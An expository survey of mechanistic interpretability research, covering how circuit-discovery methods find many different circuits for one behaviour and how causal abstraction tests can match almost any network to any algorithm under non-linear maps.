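Researchers can learn what the rest of a network does with an activation by tracing a circuit, a subgraph that reproduces a behaviour. They used to trace circuits by hand, but software can now repeat the search hundreds of times. It often finds different circuits for the same behaviour, although researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task as if there were only one. The different circuits could be rival mechanisms or several descriptions of one mechanism.

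### How to find a circuit

The search starts with a behaviour and a set of prompts that bring it out. For the "Mary and John" sentences, the researcher might score the model by how much more probable it makes "Mary" than "John". The researcher also pairs each prompt with a corrupted version, which is similar but lacks the information that leads to the right answer.

The choice of prompts affects which circuit researchers find. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentences came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. A researcher who averaged over all the sentences would get a blend of the two groups' circuits and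 might report it as the circuit for agreement.

A new sample of prompts can also change the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time. On average, 56% of the edges that appeared in at least one of two circuits appeared in both. Some of this variation comes from the network itself. When they measured edges exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect often varied across prompts by about half its average size. The fast approximations that most researchers use added further noise. Wu and colleagues' improved approximation makes circuits vary less between samples, but it doesn't remove the differences between templates.

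The researcher also has to choose how large the graph's parts should be. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two sizes on six tasks in five models. With attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, about 89% of a typical prompt's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With single neurons as the parts, however, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit recurred in at least half of the prompts.

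Next the researcher patches the parts, replacing their activations with zero, an average, or their values on another prompt. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their activations barely change between questions, so the model depends on them to answer, but they don't seem to carry information specific to Paris. The choice of replacement therefore determines whether they count as part of the circuit for "the capital of France".

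The software then prunes the graph. A widely used program called ACDC works backwards from the output, corrupting one edge at a time. It removes edge $e$ for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus \{e\}}\big) < \tau$$

Here $C$ is the set of edges that remain, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the pruned model's predictions are from the full model's, and the researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$.

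Suppose edges $a$ and $b$ carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. For the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

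Faster methods estimate every edge's effect from gradients and keep the highest-scoring parts. Li and Subramani compared two such methods, using attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and found that their circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%. One of the methods gave circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 56%.

Finally, the researcher tests the circuit. It is sufficient if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is corrupted, and necessary if the model fails when only the circuit is corrupted.

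Better statistics can make the search much more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that keeps a component only if it appears often enough under 1,000 random deletions. Across 40 random seeds, its circuits for 100 classes of image overlapped by 97% on average. But a stable method may just make the same arbitrary choice every time, as ACDC would if it always tried $a$ before $b$. Méloux and colleagues therefore distinguish instability from non-identifiability, where several explanations would still fit even with unlimited data. Testing for non-identifiability directly requires a network small enough to check every candidate.

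### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* does this for networks that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The paper compares two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, a researcher finds a subgraph that gives the right answers by itself and then works out what each of its neurons computes. In the algorithm-first strategy, the researcher proposes an algorithm, looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values, and tests each match with interchange interventions.

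Two explanations of the same behaviour count as incompatible if they use the same strategy but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations that differ only because they have different purposes or describe different levels do not count.

The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. To interpret a circuit, the researchers gave each neuron a cut-off above which it counts as "on", and a logic gate that matched its pattern of being on or off. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. In the algorithm-first search, the researchers tried only two algorithms. Both could be mapped onto the network with an IIA of 100%, in 159 ways altogether.

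A second network of the same shape shows what rival interpretations look like. One of its circuits uses four hidden neurons, each of which receives both values from the stage before:

$$(p, q) \;\rightarrow\; (H_1, H_2) \;\rightarrow\; (H_3, H_4) \;\rightarrow\; \text{output}$$

The paper lists 24 readings of this circuit. These two disagree about every neuron:

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
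| $H_1$ | on above −0.003: "not both inputs" | on above 0.321: "neither input" |
| $H_2$ | on above 0.693: "neither input" | on above 0.230: "not both inputs" |
| $H_3$ | on above 0.151: "if $H_1$, then $H_2$" | on above 0.397: "not $H_2$" |
| $H_4$ | on above 0.777: "$H_1$ or $H_2$" | on above 0.987: "$H_2$ but not $H_1$" |
| Output | "not $H_3$" | "$H_4$" |

Both give the right answer on every input, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

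| True inputs | A: $H_1, H_2, H_3, H_4$ → output | B: $H_1, H_2, H_3, H_4$ → output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 → 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 → 0 |
| One | 1, 0, 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 → 1 |
| Both | 0, 0, 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 → 0 |

This is possible because the neurons can take more than two values. $H_1$ is high when neither input is true, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. It therefore means "not both" if the cut-off is low and "neither" if the cut-off is high. In reading A, the output reverses $H_3$ and does not depend on $H_4$, whereas in reading B it copies $H_4$ and does not depend on $H_3$.

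We could distinguish these two readings by running the network with both inputs false but setting $H_1$ to the value it has when only $p$ is true. In reading A, $H_1$ stays on, so the output should stay false. In reading B, $H_1$ switches off, which turns $H_4$ on, so the output should become true. The circuit-first search checked the gates only against activations that occur when the network runs normally, so a stricter test that included such swaps would probably eliminate many of the 45,500 interpretations.

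The algorithm-first results are harder to dismiss, because those explanations had to pass interchange interventions. In the second network, four of 56 formulas for XOR had perfect matches, with a total of 12 mappings. But not all of these mappings are meaningfully different. Two of the formulas differ only in whether the neurons store a statement or its negation. Much of the remaining ambiguity is about location, since either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could store "at least one input is true".

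As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first mapping.

By contrast, training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations as the gates increased from one to four, with no clear change after that. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with more to do should use its neurons more efficiently.

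They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images from MNIST, a standard collection. Its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers have any valid circuit. But the layers they searched were again only three neurons wide, so this is little evidence of how many valid circuits wide layers have.

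### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in pretrained language models. They used a copying task in which a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and should then predict the sixth word. Induction heads provide this ability.

They made four versions of the task, with words ranging from rare to common, and a fifth with a natural mixture. They then ran ACDC three times on each version, with fresh prompts each time, in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave them 75 circuits.

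In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by only 37% on average, but circuits from repeated searches in the same band overlapped by only 39%. Most of the difference between circuits therefore had nothing to do with word frequency, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered to the model's behaviour. They started with the edges common to all five versions and added the edges that appeared in only one. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other versions was 81–97% of the gain on the version those edges came from. Edges that ACDC had selected only for rare words were thus nearly as useful for common ones.

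Edges that appeared in at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. But in the largest model, the edges common to all five versions recovered only 14% of the performance. The core is therefore more a set of edges that most searches include than a fixed list of indispensable edges.

The core, meaning the parts common to all versions, fits a known mechanism. Induction heads and the previous-word heads they depend on were both heavily concentrated there.

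Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between prompts with rare and common words. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, and swaps between frequency bands worked as well as swaps within one. This is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it seems, because the most successful swaps were late in the network, for example at layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then, the residual stream may already contain the answer, and two different mechanisms could have put it there in the same form.

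They repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement and found much the same pattern. Only the 410-million-parameter model had a statistically clear advantage, of 1.9 percentage points, on the frequency band its circuit came from.

A failure to find separate mechanisms means little if the tests couldn't have detected them. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small Transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers. In those six, circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

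The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as these, but it might miss subtler differences in a large model. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions in the text at once, so two mechanisms that used the same edge at different positions could look identical. It also can't detect differences between features inside a single component.

### The grain of the test

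A circuit's score also depends on how much of the network the test leaves intact. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and ACDC keeps only two of those 50 connections (edges) in the circuit. An edge-level test corrupts the other 48, while a source-level test leaves all 50 intact because the head contributes at least one edge to the circuit. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use this more lenient kind of test, at the level of components.

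For the edges common to all five versions of the copying task, the source-level test gave accuracies 22 to 85 percentage points higher than the edge-level test. The gap was largest in the largest model, where the common edges appeared able to do nearly the whole task under the source-level test but could do very little of it by themselves.

Source-level tests, which leave a head's connections intact, are still reasonable when someone claims only that certain heads matter. But a claim about which connections carry the information needs a test of those connections.

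### Rival mechanisms or rival descriptions?

The XOR study suggests that a network's behaviour has many incompatible explanations, while the Pythia study suggests that many circuits describe one mechanism. They disagree partly about what counts as a different explanation. The XOR study counts the same algorithm in a different part of the network as a different explanation. By that standard, many of the 75 Pythia circuits would be incompatible too. Makou and colleagues instead ask whether the circuits do the same job and can replace one another.

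Yavuz's second experiment shows why many circuits need not mean many mechanisms. It used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Setting 12 neurons to the values they have on the first step alone often made the model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it.

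Suppose each of the 12 neurons pushes the model one point from "Paris" towards "France", and "Paris" starts 3.5 points ahead. Any four neurons are then enough to put "France" ahead, so there are 495 smallest sufficient sets, and many pairs of these sets share no neurons. It would be odd to count these as 495 mechanisms, since each set is just a selection of neurons that contribute to one sum in the same way. If "Paris" starts 6.5 points ahead, seven neurons are needed, and any two sets of seven share at least two neurons.

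The real neurons behaved roughly like this. Their effects were nearly additive, although a combination usually had somewhat less effect than the sum of its parts. Separate sufficient subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, but in 4 of 13 where it had a larger one. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory, partly because the cutoff between small and larger preferences was chosen after some of the results had been seen.

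Chen and colleagues give the best evidence for rival mechanisms in a real language model. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the "Mary and John" task, penalising the reuse of edges from circuits already found. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined set. Each circuit always scored the right name above the wrong one, even with every other edge set to zero. Only 11 edges appeared in every one of 20 such circuits.

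Redundancy was already familiar from the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Other researchers have described a "hydra effect", in which later parts of a network compensate for a disabled layer or head. Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are different because these are already active when the model runs normally.

Chen and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt that the two circuits are independent routes. Nearly all of the second circuit lies outside the first, so if they were independent, the second should keep working when the first is gone. But when the first circuit was removed and everything else kept, accuracy fell to 46%, which is no better than guessing between two names. The 96 edges that the circuits share may matter a great deal, or the roughly 30,000 edges in neither circuit may interfere once the first is missing. Either way, a subgraph that can do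 the task in isolation may not be one that the full model relies on. With so many edges to choose from, the search may be able to assemble a working circuit that the model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it assumes much of what is in dispute. Its assumptions are that the effects of edges simply add up and that two sets of edges with little overlap have nearly the same total effect. The theorem shows that both sets can then preserve the model's answers, but it doesn't establish that GPT-2 contains two such sets.

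Their clearest evidence of redundancy comes from a much smaller circuit of three edges, which reached 86.7% accuracy on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Someone who removed the edges only one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

Experimenters should therefore remove candidate circuits both separately and together. Makou and colleagues say that only this kind of test could establish whether a model really has several independent pathways for one behaviour. For two circuits A and B, the main possibilities are:

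| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Removing A affects some inputs, and removing B affects others | Separate mechanisms for different cases |
| Removing either has little effect, but removing both stops the behaviour | Two redundant mechanisms |
| Removing the edges they don't share has little effect, but removing the shared ones stops the behaviour | One mechanism with two descriptions |

The second result is harder to interpret if B is a backup that starts contributing only after A is removed. Experimenters can check for this by measuring how much B contributes while A is intact. Real networks may also give mixed results, especially if many parts make small contributions.

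Removing circuits won't show which of two algorithms a network uses if both algorithms use the same neurons. Researchers need a test in which the two would produce different outputs, such as the swap that distinguishes readings A and B of the XOR network.

### From toy networks to large models

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so an explanation has few ways to fail. A language model accepts a practically unlimited number of prompts, and each can test an explanation. Language models also learn many tasks at once, and learning multiple tasks reduced the number of explanations for the toy networks. Both differences could reduce the number of explanations that fit a large model.

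On the other hand, the number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the toy networks, and large models have far more components from which a circuit could be built. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. The studies of pretrained models confirm that several circuits can pass the usual tests for one behaviour, but they don't establish that those models contain thousands of incompatible algorithms for it, because nobody can list all the candidates in a network of that size.

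The evidence also comes from fairly small models, the largest of which has about 4 billion parameters. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were less stable in Llama models with a billion parameters than in GPT-2 small. The tasks were mostly short and artificial, such as copying a word or choosing between two names. An ability that draws on many kinds of knowledge might have several separate mechanisms even if copying has only one.

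## When does a network really compute a proposed algorithm?

A circuit shows which components a behaviour depends on, but researchers usually also want to know which algorithm those components carry out. Interchange interventions don't always settle this, as the XOR study showed. Much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a match between an algorithm's variables and parts of the network. If researchers can describe a network's internal states however they like, they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

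### Two routes to one result

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model, such as a network, and a simpler one, such as an algorithm. We can change something inside the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. We can also translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. If both methods always give the same result, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

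Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this with two maps. The state map $\tau$ turns states of the low-level system $\mathcal{L}$ into states of the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$, and the intervention map $\omega$ does the same for interventions. For every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

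Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the system after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all its variables once it has run.

Their example is a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of things and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. If one pair is a diamond and a square and the other is a smile and a frown, the correct answer is "yes", because the members of each pair differ. If the second pair is two smiles instead, the correct answer is "no". Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

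The obvious algorithm is a circuit of three XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. $B_1$ compares $A_1$ with $A_2$, $B_2$ compares $A_3$ with $A_4$, and $C$ compares $B_1$ with $B_2$ to give the answer.

The next example is a small network, adapted from theirs, whose inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ are each 0 or 1. ReLU again turns negative numbers into zero.

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad u_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

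Later units add these up into $d_1 = u_1 + u_2$ and $d_2 = u_3 + u_4$, and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big)$$

The answer is "yes" if $y$ is zero. Together, $u_1$ and $u_2$ correspond to $B_1$, since they are equal exactly when the first pair matches, but no single unit does. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1 the first pair differs and the second matches, so $y = 1 - 0.99 = 0.01$ and the answer is "no". If we replace $u_1$ and $u_2$ with their values on an input whose first pair matches, both become zero, $y$ becomes zero, and the answer changes to "yes". Changing $B_1$ from 0 to 1 in the circuit has the same effect.

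This is a constructive abstraction. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables and ignores the rest, such as the later units here. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. The 2023 paper that describes the two-unit network rotated by 20 degrees also reports a test of a larger network trained on the two-pairs task. The test found no grouping of neurons that matched the circuit, but it did find a match after the axes of a hidden layer were rotated.

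### A circuit and its twin

Rotating the axes is one kind of translation. A translation describes a system with new variables, so that each setting of the old variables corresponds to exactly one setting of the new ones. Geiger and colleagues' second circuit shows why a translation may not be harmless, even though it loses no information.

In the twin, $D_1$ compares the first pair, as $B_1$ did. But $D_2$ computes the whole answer from all four inputs, and $C$ just copies $D_2$.

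| $A_1, A_2, A_3, A_4$ | First circuit: $B_1, B_2$ | Twin: $D_1, D_2$ | $C$ in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

We can always recover the first circuit's variables from the twin's. $B_1$ is $D_1$, and $B_2$ is 1 whenever $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal.

However, the two circuits seem to work differently. Flipping $B_1$ always flips the first circuit's answer, but flipping $D_1$ never changes the twin's answer, because nothing later in the twin depends on $D_1$. To imitate setting $B_1$ to 1, we have to hold $D_1$ at 1 and rewire $D_2$ so that it encodes only whether the second pair matches. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, this changes the twin's answer from 0 to 1, as setting $B_1$ to 1 does in the first circuit.

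Every intervention on the first circuit has a counterpart of this sort in the twin, so the equation above holds. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. A system implements an algorithm if one of its permitted translations has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. The twin implements the first circuit if every translation is permitted. If only linear translations are permitted, the translation above doesn't qualify, because no weighted sum of $D_1$ and $D_2$ determines whether they are equal.

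### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers raised this problem long before Transformers existed. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system goes through the steps of every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. John Searle argued that for any program and any sufficiently complex object, the object implements the program under some description. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes both claims and discusses what makes a rock compute something, or nothing, instead of everything.

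The argument assumes only that we can define states however we like. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, P and Q, and the atoms of a rock are in arrangements $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ at four successive moments. If we define P as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and Q as "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock goes through P, Q, P, Q, as the machine would.

A real computer would also have behaved correctly if it had started in a different state or received a different input, so we could require the rock to match those other runs as well as the single run it has been matched to. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which reviews the debate, Putnam's arguments extend to this stricter requirement, because someone who may group physical states arbitrarily can match the other runs too.

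David Chalmers responded by requiring more structure. In his account, a state of the computation has several components, each component must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Labelling whole states of the rock is therefore no longer enough to satisfy the definition. Geiger and colleagues think that causal abstraction captures the spirit of this answer. But causal abstraction also shows that the answer is incomplete, because a translation can produce new "parts", and Chalmers's requirement rules out less if any translation is allowed.

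### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how little force is left. They call the translation an alignment map and apply a separate one to each layer of the network. If the maps can be as complicated as we like, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as texts do.
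2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a place for each variable in the right order and at least one place to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

These conditions are not hard to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that a Transformer with random starting weights meets the second condition with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly all of their possible outputs.

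The proof builds the map one entry at a time, assigning a code to the state that each input produces. For example, if a layer has two places, one for the algorithm's variable and one spare, the state from input 1 gets the code (1, 1), the state from input 2 gets (2, 2), and so on. Either number alone identifies the input, so the number in the first place determines the variable's value, whatever the variable is.

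Suppose we run input 1 but take the first number from input 3. This gives the code (3, 1), which no input produces, so the codebook has no entry for it yet. We work out what the algorithm would answer after this swap, find a state from which the network gives that answer, and enter that state as the meaning of (3, 1), so the swap succeeds. We never run out of states, because each answer has a continuous region of states that lead to it, while the swaps can be listed one by one.

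Whoever writes the codebook does all the computing, because they have to calculate the algorithm's answers in advance. The network only has to be able to produce each answer somehow.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps, because a proof that the maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find one. They compared three kinds of map. The simplest left the neurons as they were, the second was linear and could rotate the axes, and the third was a reversible neural network that could bend the space. They scored each map by its IIA on interventions held out from training.

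The first experiment used the two-pairs task and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, IIA for the obvious algorithm dropped considerably in the third layer. A researcher might infer that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate by that layer. With non-linear maps, however, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% even in networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

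They then used sentences of the "Mary and John" kind and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size, although only the two larger models learn the task even with full training.

The codebook makes it possible for a model that can't do a task to pass a test for how it does the task. IIA measures only what happens after swaps. A swap between two different inputs can create a combination that the model never reaches by itself, and the map then determines which state, and therefore which answer, follows.

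As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient. The 410-million-parameter model started to get the names right at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

Their most telling experiment uses networks whose algorithm they chose themselves. The task has three pairs. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches", two algorithms give the same answer on every input:

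- the expanded form, "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)", which stores the two bracketed results;
- the factored form, "$b$ and ($a$ or $c$)", which stores $b$ and the bracketed result.

Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store the expanded form's variables in particular second-layer neurons, and other networks to store the factored form's variables. They then tested both algorithms on each kind of network.

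| Network trained to use | Map | IIA, expanded form | IIA, factored form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded form | Linear | Perfect | About 75% |
| Factored form | Linear | About 65% | Perfect |
| Either | Non-linear | Perfect or nearly so | Perfect or nearly so |

So the non-linear maps hid a difference that the researchers knew was there, because they had built it in.

Researchers therefore face what is called the non-linear representation dilemma. If they permit only linear maps, they may miss anything the network stores in another way. If they permit all maps, the test no longer rules anything out, and they have no principled way to set a limit in between. A similar problem arose in an older debate about probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe could be before it was learning the property itself instead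 of reading it from the activations.

### Should only linear maps count?

The most common response is to keep the linear restriction. The table above supports it, since linear maps picked out the right algorithm both times. But the training partly ensured this result by tying each variable to particular neurons, which is the easiest arrangement for a linear map to find. The rotated network from 2023 is better evidence in this respect, because its training did not specify where to store its comparisons and a rotation was still enough to find them.

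We also have reason to expect linear storage, because a layer typically begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. Later parts of a network can therefore easily use whatever lies along a fixed direction. Geiger and colleagues list work on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and grammar that assumes linear structure. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption when they map brain recordings to a model.

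But some networks do store information non-linearly. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can learn to repeat sequences using "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's position. When the same symbol occurs in two positions, both occurrences lie on the same line, so no choice of axes separates them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. A linear map can pick out the plane that contains the circle of weekdays, so the circle isn't such a case.

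Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA of linear maps followed the model's accuracy during training much more closely than that of non-linear maps. They were inclined to take this as support for linear storage, but admitted that they couldn't turn the intuition into an argument. They also found linear maps whose IIA was higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn some of the task themselves.

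### Illusions

Several researchers have since asked whether linear maps are safe. The dispute began when *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) described an "interpretability illusion" in a network with three hidden neurons. Neurons $h_1$ and $h_3$ copy the input, and $h_2$ is always zero. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so it always equals the input and ignores $h_1$.

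We run the network on 1 and swap in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The difference of 4 in $h_1$ spreads equally over both neurons. $h_1$ rises from 1 to 3, which has no effect, and $h_2$ rises from 0 to 2. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had swapped $h_3$. The test suggests that the network stores its input along this direction, although in normal operation it uses $h_3$, and $h_2$ is inactive.

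The same paper suggests ways to catch this. One is to repeat the swap without the component that nothing later in the network uses. In this example, that leaves only $h_2$, which is zero in both runs, so the effect vanishes. Another is to check whether the component with the effect varies when the network runs normally.

Zhengxuan Wu and others, one of whom co-wrote the original paper, replied in 2024 that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a method, and that using directions which later layers ignore isn't wrong in itself. That seems fair, within limits, because a network can store something along a direction that only partly overlaps with what later layers read, and a correct description of that direction will include the unread part. They also pointed out that how much to worry depends on what one means by a cause.

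The most recent work makes the problem harder to dismiss. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and imagine adding a neuron that registers the subject's gender but connects to nothing. Let the neuron be −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and let the model's number direction be −1 for a singular subject, with "are" as the prediction whenever it is above zero. (The numbers are made up.) A direction halfway between the two links them:

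| | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | is |
| First sentence, with the linked direction from the second | 0 | 2 | are |

The model never uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", but the swap changes the verb as if it did. This happens because the map has combined a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

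Real models have no such added neurons, but they contain directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task. Parasite features turned up in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, in a search that used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Unlike $h_2$, the direction that controls the output is active in normal operation, so checking for a dormant component won't reveal it.

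The way researchers train these maps can also exaggerate their effects. The standard method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until swaps along it produce the output that the algorithm predicts. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask in *Whose Effect Is It?* why the direction it finds often changes the output more than copying the network's whole state does. In one earlier study, a single direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole state scored 100%.

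They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In a small model that judged film reviews, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole state, so the remaining directions must have moved it back by about twice the whole-state effect. Training that rewards larger effects will find such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole-state effect, most of the excess disappeared.

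The proposed remedy takes little extra work because copying the whole state involves no learning. Researchers can report the effect of that copy beside the effect of the learned intervention, and be suspicious if the learned effect is larger. This check can miss some parasite features, since the total effect of a false link could still be smaller than the effect of copying the whole state.

### Natural parts and meaningful parts

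Some philosophers would restrict the maps differently, by admitting only natural variables. This would probably exclude the codebook, whose entries have nothing in common except that they give the right answers. But the restriction needs a standard of naturalness that isn't simply copied from science, the same worry Franklin-Hall raised about "natural" properties.

Others appeal to representation. On their view, a system computes something only if its internal states stand for the things that the computation is about. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property:

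- the state carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to perform its task;
- the state can sometimes be wrong about the property.

In the twin circuit, $D_1$ carries the information that the first pair matches, but the twin doesn't use it, so $D_1$ fails the second condition. This agrees with the intuition that the twin works differently. However, we could instead take the whole operation of holding $D_1$ fixed and rewiring $D_2$ to represent the match. This operation does control the answer in the right way, and Geiger and colleagues think that the account pushes us towards such abstract items.

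The third condition causes more trouble. Suppose a network follows the XNOR circuit except that it treats one particular pair of different shapes as the same. Judged against the XNOR circuit, it misrepresents this pair. But a slightly different algorithm, which counts the pair as a match, describes the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network makes no mistake. To find an error, we must already have preferred the simpler and less accurate algorithm. If what a state represents depends on which algorithm the system implements, we can't use representation to decide which algorithm that is. We would first need an independent account of what internal states represent.

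### A thin notion of implementation

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to keep a definition of implementation that allows any translation, even though every network that meets the conditions then implements every algorithm for its task, a result most people would want to avoid. They argue that if an explanation should show how to control a system and what would happen if we changed it, the contrived translations do this perfectly. A true claim that a network implements an algorithm may still explain very little.

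They also want a good explanation to help us predict what the system will do in new circumstances, because we only ever see a small sample of its behaviour, we often want to know how it will change with further training, and most tasks have no sharp boundary. If a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces using the XNOR circuit, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect the child to solve it with arrows too. If the child fails, we were wrong about the general ability, however well the circuit fitted the results with shapes and faces.

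The codebook does badly by this standard because it has entries only for inputs that somebody has already worked through, so it is no help with arrows. Sutter and colleagues agree, and describe their own proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

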